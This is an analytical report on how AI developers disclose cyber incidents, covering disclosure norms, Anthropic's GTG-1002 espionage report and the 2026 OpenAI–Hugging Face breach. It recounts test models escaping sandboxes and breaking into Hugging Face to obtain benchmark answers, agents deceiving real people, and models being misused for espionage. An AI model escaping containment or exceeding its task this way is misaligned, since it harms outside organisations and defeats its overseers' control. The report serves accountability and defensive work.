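# How AI Developers Disclose Cyber Incidents Caused by Their Models

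## What gets disclosed, and how software security normally does it

AI developers, or labs, are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general AI models. In 2025 and 2026, models from several labs broke into other organisations' computer systems. Attackers were directing some of these models. Others were taking part in safety tests and entered systems that nobody had told them to access. After each break-in, someone had to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Disclosure covers both notification (telling an affected party or an authority privately) and publication.

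On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in five days earlier without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had three things to disclose. The models had used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software, which that firm needed to fix. They had been inside Hugging Face's systems, which Hugging Face needed to clean up. And they had gone there without being instructed to, which matters to anyone who runs similar tests. Security teams have established routines for reporting flaws and break-ins, but much less guidance on reporting how a model behaved.

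### Misuse and unintended action

In a misuse incident, people direct a model to attack someone. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) concerns one of these: a group that Anthropic believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had turned the company's coding tool on roughly thirty organisations. In an unintended-action incident, a model harms or enters outside systems though no one told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, drew much the same line after an incident in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) distinguishes deliberate misuse of public models from unintended action by agents in research settings. (An agent is an AI model that has tools and carries out a task over many steps on its own.)

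NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed sorting incidents differently, with one category for attacks on AI systems and another for "misuse or malfunction", in which the AI is the source of the harm. Both kinds of incident described above would fall into the second category. That grouping is too coarse for thinking about disclosure, because the developer's position is so different in the two kinds of incident, though it may be fine for organising a response team.

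When a customer misuses a model to carry out an attack, the developer has records of what the customer asked for and what the model produced, and it may notice the attack before the victims do. But it sees only part of the attack. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that it could see only how its own model, Claude, was used. The developer can cut the attacker off and pass on what it knows. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a similar routine of detecting the activity, investigating it, attributing it where the evidence allows, and banning the accounts. In the espionage case, the company also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

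A developer that is a witness to someone else's attack has some good reasons to be slow or vague in public. Police may be investigating, and a detailed account of how the developer caught one attacker would help the next one. Developers also publish many misuse cases in batches. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out in September and covered operations that the company had disrupted since the previous December, so some of them may have gone unpublished for most of a year. Publishing these cases is fairly comfortable for the developer because the report mainly shows the company catching criminals, even though it also shows that an attacker got some use out of the product.

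In an unintended-action incident, the developer is itself a cause of the intrusion. It often has the best record of what happened, because it can read the model's commands and much of its written reasoning, while the victim may have noticed nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had detected the activity. Without a notice from the developer, they might never have known. But the developer also has more to lose by disclosing, because the same record could bear on its legal liability. One of the usual reasons for withholding information mostly disappears, however, because there is no criminal to tip off.

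Responsibility is less clear when an outside tester runs the model. In AISI's incident, AISI ran models from Anthropic and OpenAI on its own machines, with settings it had chosen, and it published the account. In the three Anthropic cases, the test environment belonged to Irregular, a testing company, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left it open to the internet. The developer and the tester can each hold part of the record, and each can reasonably think the other should disclose the incident first.

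### Why the tests run with safeguards reduced

Most of the unintended-action incidents began in cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, which has long been used to train human security specialists. The tester hides a piece of text, called the flag, on another machine in a practice network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The tester usually doesn't prescribe a method. Anthropic began running cyber evaluations in February 2025 with 40 of these challenges and has added harder tests as its models improved.

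Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. These protections interfere with cyber evaluations. If a classifier halts the model halfway through an attack, the developer learns little from the score about what the model could do for somebody who got past the classifier. In its later technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says it left the classifiers off for this reason. It wants to estimate the most that a model can do, and then design safeguards to match.

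"Reduced" covers a range of settings. The models in Anthropic's three incidents ran without classifiers or misuse monitoring but kept their ordinary safety training. OpenAI described its models as having reduced cyber refusals, which suggests that the models themselves were changed too. These details matter for judging a disclosure because they affect how far the behaviour might carry over to the product customers use.

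With the safeguards down, the main protection for everyone else is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions away from real systems. Sandboxes also vary in how isolated they are. OpenAI's had no direct internet connection, but it let models install software packages through an internal go-between. Anthropic believed that Irregular's environment was offline. AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it. AISI could therefore truthfully report that no agent had escaped its sandbox, even though agents had acted against real people and organisations, so "escape" accurately describes only some of these incidents.

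Cyber evaluations are also a likely place for such incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Even a rare behaviour therefore has many chances to appear. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model is told to attack something, but nobody intended the actual target or, in AISI's case, some of the methods, which included deceiving real people.

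Developers and testers tend to stress that the public cannot buy the model in the configuration that caused the incident. This is relevant to the risk from ordinary use, but it does not lessen the harm to the organisation whose systems the model entered. Models with reduced safeguards are also used outside test environments. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that some partners had access to Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and OpenAI's trusted access scheme gives vetted defenders models with fewer cyber restrictions.

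### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

For flaws in software there is a mature routine, coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, and the details become public after a fix or an agreed deadline. The most recent official guidance is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK. It came out on 15 July, six days before OpenAI's announcement. For cases that need a go-between, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes its own procedure in detail. Put together, the usual course runs like this:

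1. The finder sends the maker a private report, with a summary of the flaw and ideally a minimal demonstration. If the maker is hard to reach, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CISA suggests that makers respond within a set time, such as two to three business days.
2. The maker (or the coordinator) checks the report and judges how serious the flaw is. The parties settle on a publication date, and the period until then is the embargo.
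3. The maker develops a fix. Where other companies build the faulty code into their own products, CERT/CC tries to get the fix to them privately before publication.
4. The maker or the coordinator assigns a CVE, a public identifier for that one specific flaw.
5. CERT/CC shows a draft advisory to the maker and the finder, typically one to two weeks ahead of the date.
6. The parties publish their advisories, and the CVE record goes onto a public list.

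The last step mainly serves the people who run the affected software. CISA wants an advisory to cover the affected products and versions, the root cause, the severity, the available fixes and workarounds, and whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. With that information, an administrator can search an inventory for the named version and install the update or switch off the vulnerable feature the same day. The CVE gives scanners, suppliers and government agencies a common identifier for the flaw. CISA also asks makers to keep advisories free of paywalls and logins, and warns them against "silent fixes", where the maker repairs a flaw without mentioning it and customers see no reason to install the update quickly.

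The main disagreement is over how long the private phase should last. The *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sets the best-known deadline. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a stricter deadline but allows exceptions more readily, while CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* sets the timing case by case.

| Organisation | Usual time limit | If attackers are already using the flaw | If no fix arrives |
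|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days to fix; details follow 30 days after the fix | 7 days to fix; details follow 30 days after the fix | Publishes at the deadline, with a short grace period if a fix is close |
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the first report | Likely to publish sooner | Publishes anyway |
| CISA | No fixed limit | Weighs this in setting the date | May publish from day 45 if the maker is unresponsive or won't set a reasonable date |

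If a maker ships a fix on day 47, Google's rule is to publish the technical details on day 77. The extra month gives users time to install the update before attackers can study the details. The seven-day limit applies to flaws that attackers are exploiting against real users. A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits before the maker knows about it. The seven-day limit arguably also covers a zero-day that a model has just used against a real company.

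In an FAQ that it has kept up to date, Google Project Zero (2019) defends deadlines against the objection that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Its researchers had let makers choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Waiting can do harm because attackers regularly find the same flaws. The team also argues that a typical report describes only one part of a working attack, so the few attackers able to build the rest could have managed without the report.

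By the team's count in July 2025, makers had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days since February 2015, and another 238 within the grace period. Only 60 went public with no patch available. These figures can't say how quickly the makers would have moved without a deadline, but taken with the earlier experience they make a decent case. CISA's 2026 guidance leans the same way on long embargoes. It warns that they don't necessarily reduce risk, and that leaks become more likely as more parties learn the secret. (Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" more narrowly, for the older arrangement in which the maker sets the date. CISA's usage, which allows for deadlines, is the one followed here.)

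Since July 2025, Project Zero has been trialling short public notices, published within about a week of reporting a flaw to the product's maker (Willis, 2025). Each notice names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the day the deadline expires, but leaves out anything that would materially help someone find the flaw. Willis was mainly concerned about companies further down the supply chain, which often didn't know that a fix was on its way to them. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero listed six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. The trial is a useful precedent for AI incidents because it shows that an early notice can be very short and still tell people what to watch.

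### Notices, indicators and post-mortems

Coordinated disclosure deals with a weakness in a product. Breach notification is a separate duty that arises once someone has used a weakness to get in. The organisation that was broken into normally notifies the customers or partners whose data the intruder may have reached, and in many cases a regulator. The law often sets a deadline, which varies by country, industry and kind of data, and contracts can add their own. People who receive a notice can change passwords, revoke access keys and look for signs that someone has used the stolen data, while a regulator can ask questions and order improvements. These responses depend on the notice specifying which accounts or records the intruder reached, and when.

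In an unintended-action incident, the party responsible for the intruder may have to inform the victim, which reverses the usual direction of disclosure. The normal order of private notice before publication still makes sense, because a victim that learns of a break-in from the news has lost time in which it could have fixed the security flaw. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July 2026 and published on 30 July. AISI also told GitHub, the code-sharing platform where its agents had been active, before publishing. The two then worked together to remove what the agents had left behind.

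Notification reaches only the victims that somebody has already identified. To find the rest, investigators share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as an internet address or a file signature, that let others check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. A victim, security company, government agency or AI developer may publish indicators in an advisory or share them privately with organisations it trusts. Senders often add a Traffic Light Protocol label to show how widely recipients may share the material; CISA's guidance has the most permissive label, TLP:CLEAR. No general deadline applies, but speed matters because attackers change addresses and companies delete old logs. A recipient can search its records for a match within minutes. After one of its models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, Anthropic gave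 the registry's team the relevant indicators.

The post-mortem comes last, often weeks or months after the event. In it, the organisation responsible gives a full account of what happened, why, and what will change. It is most useful to other organisations that might have the same weakness, because they can compare their own set-up with the one that failed. Engineers often try to keep post-mortems "blameless", which means looking for the conditions that allowed a mistake instead of the person who made it. Anthropic invoked that tradition in July 2026 when it said it would approach the fixes as though the responsibility were its alone, although its testing partner had also played a part. The tradition encourages candour about causes, but it doesn't settle who owes what to the victim, and the organisation writing the account still chooses what to include.

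A complete post-mortem takes time, so organisations often publish a preliminary disclosure while they are still investigating. OpenAI labelled its findings of 21 July preliminary, then added updates on 28 and 29 July above the original text on the same page. This is reasonable practice, but a reader in August saw a noticeably fuller statement than a reader on the first day. A fair judgement of a disclosure therefore has to take into account when each part was published.

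### Four questions for each case

The established routines suggest what to ask about every incident, whether the developer was a witness or a cause:

- **When did someone detect it?** Detection can lag far behind the intrusion. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April 2026, and the company found them in July. It also matters who noticed, because a developer that finds a problem in its own records is in a better position to warn people than one that hears about it from the victim.
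- **Whom did the developer or tester notify, and how soon?** The list may include the victims, the makers of any flawed software, the platforms that the model passed through, and the authorities. A notice to one of them does not discharge the duty to the others.
- **What did it publish?** A preliminary disclosure deserves some patience over gaps, provided that the missing facts follow. A post-mortem deserves less.
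- **What could others act on?** A patch, a CVE, an indicator or a specific setting to change all qualify. Length is a poor guide here: a long and candid narrative may contain none of them, while one line naming a product and version can be enough for an administrator to get to work.

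## Anthropic's 2025 report on an espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service. On 13 November it published a thirteen-page report and a shorter post for general readers. It called the attackers GTG-1002 and described them as a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack companies and governments. Some security experts praised Anthropic for publishing, but many complained that it had left out nearly everything they could check or use.

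### From detection to publication

The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic wrote that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. The private notices therefore went out weeks before the public report.

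The report doesn't give the number of those notices or of the banned accounts, and it doesn't name the authorities. "As appropriate" could mean that Anthropic told all of the roughly thirty targets, or only the few whose systems the group entered. An organisation that had fended off an attempt would still have wanted to know, since a state-backed group that fails once may well try again. Anthropic also didn't explain the wait before publication, though it was typical for the company, which had identified the "vibe hacking" operation in June 2025 and reported it that August.

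The attackers targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and named none of the victims. A commentary in SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 per cent, which would be three to five organisations. A rate that low could mean that the targets defended themselves well or that the attackers' method had serious limits. Readers could also easily mistake the targets for victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by attributing to Anthropic the claim that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

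### How much of the work the model did

Anthropic claimed that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but its two documents define "the work" differently. In the full report, the figure covers the "tactical" work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In the post, it covers the whole campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests but didn't publish the calculation.

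The full report has two worked examples, in which Claude ran for one to six hours and the human operator spent two to twenty minutes. By that measure the percentage is plausible, but it leaves out the setup work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had to build the framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. Claude also returned its results to a person for review before moving on to the next stage. Klein estimated that without Claude the campaign would have taken a team of about ten. His estimate is probably more useful than the percentage because it describes what the attackers gained.

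Klein correctly said that the company had never called the attack fully automatic. But Anthropic's post described it as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", which would not lead a reader to picture a person checking each stage. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered the resulting doubts. To its credit, Anthropic weakened its own account by volunteering that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its output.

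Anthropic corrected the post the day after publication. It had originally written that the AI made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. It changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", a rate lower by a factor of hundreds or more. Anthropic handled the correction well, adding a dated note at the foot of the page that quotes both wordings. The full report gives the lower rate.

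The error still mattered, because Anthropic used speed as evidence of autonomy. The corrected figure of several requests a second is too fast for a person at a keyboard, so it shows that the attackers had automated the process. It doesn't show how well the model worked without supervision, since an ordinary script can send requests at that rate.

### What a defender could use

The thirteen-page report gives security teams some useful details, including the industries the group targeted, the stages of the attack, and the points at which a person had to approve the next step. According to the report, the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools instead of custom malware. Anthropic's advice was general. The company suggested that security teams try using AI for detection and incident response, and it asked developers to keep investing in safeguards and to share information about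 threats.

The report lacked most of what a team could have acted on the same day:

- **Indicators of compromise.** It had no internet addresses, domain names or file signatures.
- **Tools.** It described them by type, such as "network scanners", without naming any.
- **Flaws.** It had no CVE numbers and no names of affected products, so nobody could tell which updates to install first.
- **Dates.** It said when Anthropic detected the campaign but not when the campaign began, and a team needs to know which months of logs to search.
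- **The model.** It named Claude and Claude Code but no version.
- **The attribution.** It did not explain why Anthropic thought that the group was Chinese.

Organisations that Anthropic contacted privately may have received some of this information, but any others that wanted to check whether the same group had been in their networks had nothing to search for.

### The argument over the missing evidence

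Within a day, Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the main complaint, that the report contained nothing for defenders to act on. In a post that CyberScoop quoted, he pointed out that it had no indicators and that existing products could already detect the techniques in it. The Stack quoted several other critics in *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. A consultant who posts as Kostas T called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn listed what such a report would normally include (domains, file signatures, the attackers' tools, recommendations) and found none of it. djnn also asked how a response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent in its network.

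Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and other organisations with which it had information-sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to give them to the general public. This partly answers the criticism, because large security firms can build private indicators into their products and protect many customers who never see the list. But outsiders couldn't tell which firms had received the indicators, or whether their own supplier was among them. BleepingComputer reported, in an article archived by the AI Incident Database, that Anthropic had not answered its requests for technical information.

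Beaumont's two points are somewhat in tension. If security products already recognised the group's tools, publishing file signatures for those tools would have added little. But addresses, even two-month-old ones, would have let organisations search their past logs for signs of the group. Those searches could have revealed victims that Anthropic had no way of seeing, such as any that the group attacked without Claude. The critics were right to want at least the addresses, unless Anthropic had a reason for secrecy that it didn't give.

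Two other publications from the previous month show that fuller disclosure was possible. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity described a group that it tracks as UTA0388 and that it believed was using AI models. According to The Stack, Volexity's report included both technical indicators and a description of the group's methods. The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had banned accounts whose activity overlapped with that group's. It gave Volexity's name for the group, which let readers look up Volexity's indicators, and the name that another firm, Proofpoint, uses for a related group. Anthropic used its own label, "GTG-1002", which had no public counterpart, so its readers could not use the name to find indicators elsewhere.

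SC Media noted that Anthropic had expressed "high confidence" in its attribution without describing its method, and that no government had publicly supported the attribution. Klein later told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the operators also mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was more evidence he couldn't disclose. The working hours are weak evidence, since anyone could imitate them. The overlaps are better evidence, but only people with access to Anthropic's data could check them.

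Some critics found the story itself implausible. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese state hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would choose a closely watched American model, and suggested to CyberScoop that it had wanted to be noticed. Later disclosures have weakened this objection. Google has since reported that Chinese espionage groups used its Gemini model. In 2026, OpenAI banned two more sets of accounts that probably belonged to Chinese operators. It remarked on the irony that they had used an American model to criticise American AI, and said it couldn't determine why they had done so.

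The third complaint was about Anthropic's motive. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Critics could point to the report's closing argument that the world needs Claude for defence, and to its mention that Anthropic's own investigators relied heavily on Claude. But LeCun's employer competed with Anthropic and had open models of its own, and none of this is evidence about whether the intrusions happened.

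OpenAI wrote in its October report that attackers were adding AI to old methods to move faster and were not gaining new offensive capability from its models. A month later, Anthropic called GTG-1002 a "fundamental shift". Each conclusion suited the company that drew it, and neither company published enough information for an outsider to decide between the two conclusions.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, seems to have taken the fairest position. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the results were. She wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failure. Some of that would help attackers, so Anthropic could reasonably have withheld part of it. A developer that receives only scorn for an incomplete report has less reason to publish another.

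### Periodic threat reports

Unlike most threat reports from AI developers, the GTG-1002 report covered a single case. OpenAI began publishing periodic threat reports in February 2024 and had reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts by October 2025. Anthropic published reports in March and August 2025 before the one on GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's summary, the August report covered a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware. Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes an AI Threat Tracker every few months.

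Google has a broader view than the other two because it can see some attacks from the victim's side, whichever company made the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, the Google subsidiary that organisations hire after a break-in. In February 2026, Google made indicators available to registered users, according to iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*. Registration lets a company keep some track of who has the list, while small organisations without a sharing agreement can still get it.

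Developers also need to hear from one another, because attackers switch between models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had confirmed one of the actors it had disrupted was the one Anthropic had recently described. By September 2026, Google had described a Chinese espionage group that could query Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex through one piece of software. If one company bans such a group without telling the others, the group can keep using the other two companies' models.

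The reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and the number of cases each company publishes depends partly on how hard it looked.

### Three reports from 2026

The newest report in Anthropic's series came out on 10 September 2026 and runs to 154 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* (2026). For OpenAI, the table uses the company's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). Google's latest tracker is dated 16 November, and the details below come from three accounts of it: Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* and Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly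 Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*.

| | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Google, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named actor | Its own labels, with links to the known groups Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters | Its own nicknames for two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese | A suspected North Korean group, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE |
| Technical indicators | Attackers' internet addresses, Telegram group IDs and malware names | No list | Detection rules for one widely used attack framework |
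| Victims told | Yes, in the ShinyHunters case | No mention | Shared intelligence with defenders |
| Account action | Banned accounts | Banned accounts | Disabled accounts and projects |
| Model and version | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families | ChatGPT, no version | Claude Code, as a tool that attackers tampered with |

Anthropic's 2026 report addresses most of the objections to its 2025 report on GTG-1002 and gives outsiders far more to test. Several of its cases include a section of indicators. It connects a Russian espionage group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It also refers readers to a July 2026 Microsoft report on one of that group's methods, so they can compare two independent accounts. In a Chinese case,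 Anthropic gives the city where it thinks the operators live, identifies two of them as undergraduates, and names the security company where one had interned.

The drawback was delay, since the oldest cases were about nine months old by publication. Addresses that old are of little use for blocking an attacker, although they can still help someone search old logs. On victims, Anthropic's general statement mentions sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and only some of the case studies, such as the one on ShinyHunters, go further.

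The OpenAI report is harder to compare because it concerns propaganda, not break-ins. There were no networks to repair, and the closest equivalent to an indicator is a screenshot or a hashtag. OpenAI does not mention warning the people whom the accounts insulted, who might have wanted to know. Its next report, in October, was also about influence operations. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes further account bans, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that OpenAI shared information with the relevant authorities.

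The disclosures are weakest on version numbers. Without one, readers can't tell whether the misused model is still on sale, or whether a later model's safeguards would have stopped the misuse. Anthropic gave the most detail by naming model families, and it used that information to report that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its newest and most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This is helpful, but it suggests that the company could name models more precisely when it wants to.

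### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the approach it had documented in GTG-1002 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google said the same month that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. The two statements are compatible because the people behind GTG-1002 had approved each main step, but they could conflict under a looser definition of "autonomous".

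By 16 November Google had moved closer to Anthropic's view. It had found an exposed server with a system that discovered and exploited flaws without human involvement in those stages, the first such system it had identified. Coin Insider reports that Google still distinguished this from an attack that runs autonomously from start to finish. Google expects sophisticated attacks of that kind within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The FBI had warned the week before about ARTEX, a framework that coordinates groups of AI agents in an attack. ARTEX's victims included South Korean financial institutions.

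The November tracker also partly answers djnn's question about how to recognise an AI agent in a network. Google found that attackers who use these frameworks currently favour speed over stealth and leave plenty of traces. It deployed detection rules based on ARTEX's behaviour and volume of activity, and Mandiant published a guide to strengthening systems against such attacks. Behaviour-based rules should stay useful for longer than a list of addresses, but they will need updating because Google expects attackers to become stealthier.

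Periodic reports are still slow compared with the attacks they describe. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an attacker who had used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in less than six hours. Help Net Security covered Google's account of the campaign in September. Other organisations could use that account to prepare for similar attacks, but the owners of the stolen passwords needed a private warning months earlier.

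## The Hugging Face breach: the first disclosures in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a public set of 898 exercises that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The models escaped their sandbox, guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers, and broke into its production systems to get them. They had access to those systems from 11 to 13 July. By the end of the month the two companies had published half a dozen statements about the breach, but none gave a complete account.

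### Hugging Face's notice of 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared three days after the intrusion ended. The company reported that someone had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and had checked its published software and found it clean. It had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

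As one of its fixes, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious warning would reach a member of staff within minutes on "any day of the week". This suggests that the weekend had slowed the response. The Wall Street Journal reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a summary in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data, and it promised to contact anyone affected. The eventual answer was fairly reassuring. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content involved was five datasets that seemed to relate to the tests, and the only customer records were technical data about search queries. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the July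 notice was as certain as a first notice should be. That seems right, because Hugging Face separated what it had checked from what it hadn't, and users could protect their accounts without waiting for the rest.

Hugging Face also didn't know whose model had attacked it. The logs showed an autonomous agent system carrying out many thousands of actions. Hugging Face suggested that the system ran on either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its best clue was that the software directing the agents looked like a tool for security research. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* still named no culprit on 20 July and treated the case as an early example of AI-led hacking.

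### How OpenAI learned that it was the cause

OpenAI had also read the notice, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI's August technical report dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July. Willison worked from the video of a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, where OpenAI had described much of the incident before the report came out.

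On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the tests, but they had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because the attacker it was investigating had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

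The company asked on Friday whether it was a victim of the breach, and on Monday it learned that it was the cause. A private exchange about credentials revealed the link, and might have done so just as well if Hugging Face had never published. But without Hugging Face's own earlier forensic work, there would have been nothing to match.

| Date | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
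| 11–13 July | Models inside Hugging Face's systems | 16 July, as "a weekend"; exact dates later in July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes, model unknown | Same day |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, about its own data | August |
| 19 July | Alert at OpenAI; staff begin stopping the tests | Partly from the press in July, fully in August |
| 20 July | Matching credentials connect the two investigations | Partly from the press in July, fully in August |
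| 21 July | OpenAI publishes | Same day |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline | Same day |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI adds updates | Same days |

### OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July

OpenAI published its post one day after linking its models to the breach, whereas Anthropic had taken about two months to disclose its espionage case. OpenAI titled the post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which doesn't make clear who broke into whom. The post opens with Hugging Face's discovery and a forecast that such incidents will become more common. OpenAI acknowledges in the second sentence that its own models caused this one.

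Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more direct on social media, where he wrote, "We had a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). But he also thanked Hugging Face for its "partnership". At least one outlet took the language literally. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* begins with the two companies announcing "a new partnership". It also dates the attack a week too late, and OpenAI's post has no dates that would have corrected the error.

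OpenAI said it released preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened and to help people "calibrate on what models are now capable of". The text serves the second purpose better, though not especially well. Readers learned that the models, without seeing the source code, had found previously unknown flaws and combined weaknesses in two companies' systems. OpenAI also included a chart of AISI's test results and concluded that abilities measured in tests also work in the real world.

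To judge the incident properly, though, a reader would need to know how hard the obstacles were. OpenAI wrote that the models had spent "a substantial amount" of computing power on escaping the test environment, but it gave no figure and didn't mention how many attempts had failed. It called the environment "highly isolated". Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by Tom's Hardware, replied that a model able to do all this "was not fully contained in a sandbox", and he called the episode a control failure. His objection grew stronger in August, when OpenAI disclosed that agents had already reached the internet through the same software in May.

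OpenAI's wording about detection misled people. Directly after describing the break-in at Hugging Face, the post states that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did notice trouble by itself, but in OpenAI's own systems, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported, as the wording suggested, that OpenAI had detected the Hugging Face attack and got in touch to disclose it. OpenAI did credit Hugging Face with stopping the activity and starting its investigation before the two teams spoke, but it gave no dates, so readers could not tell how much later OpenAI had noticed the problem.

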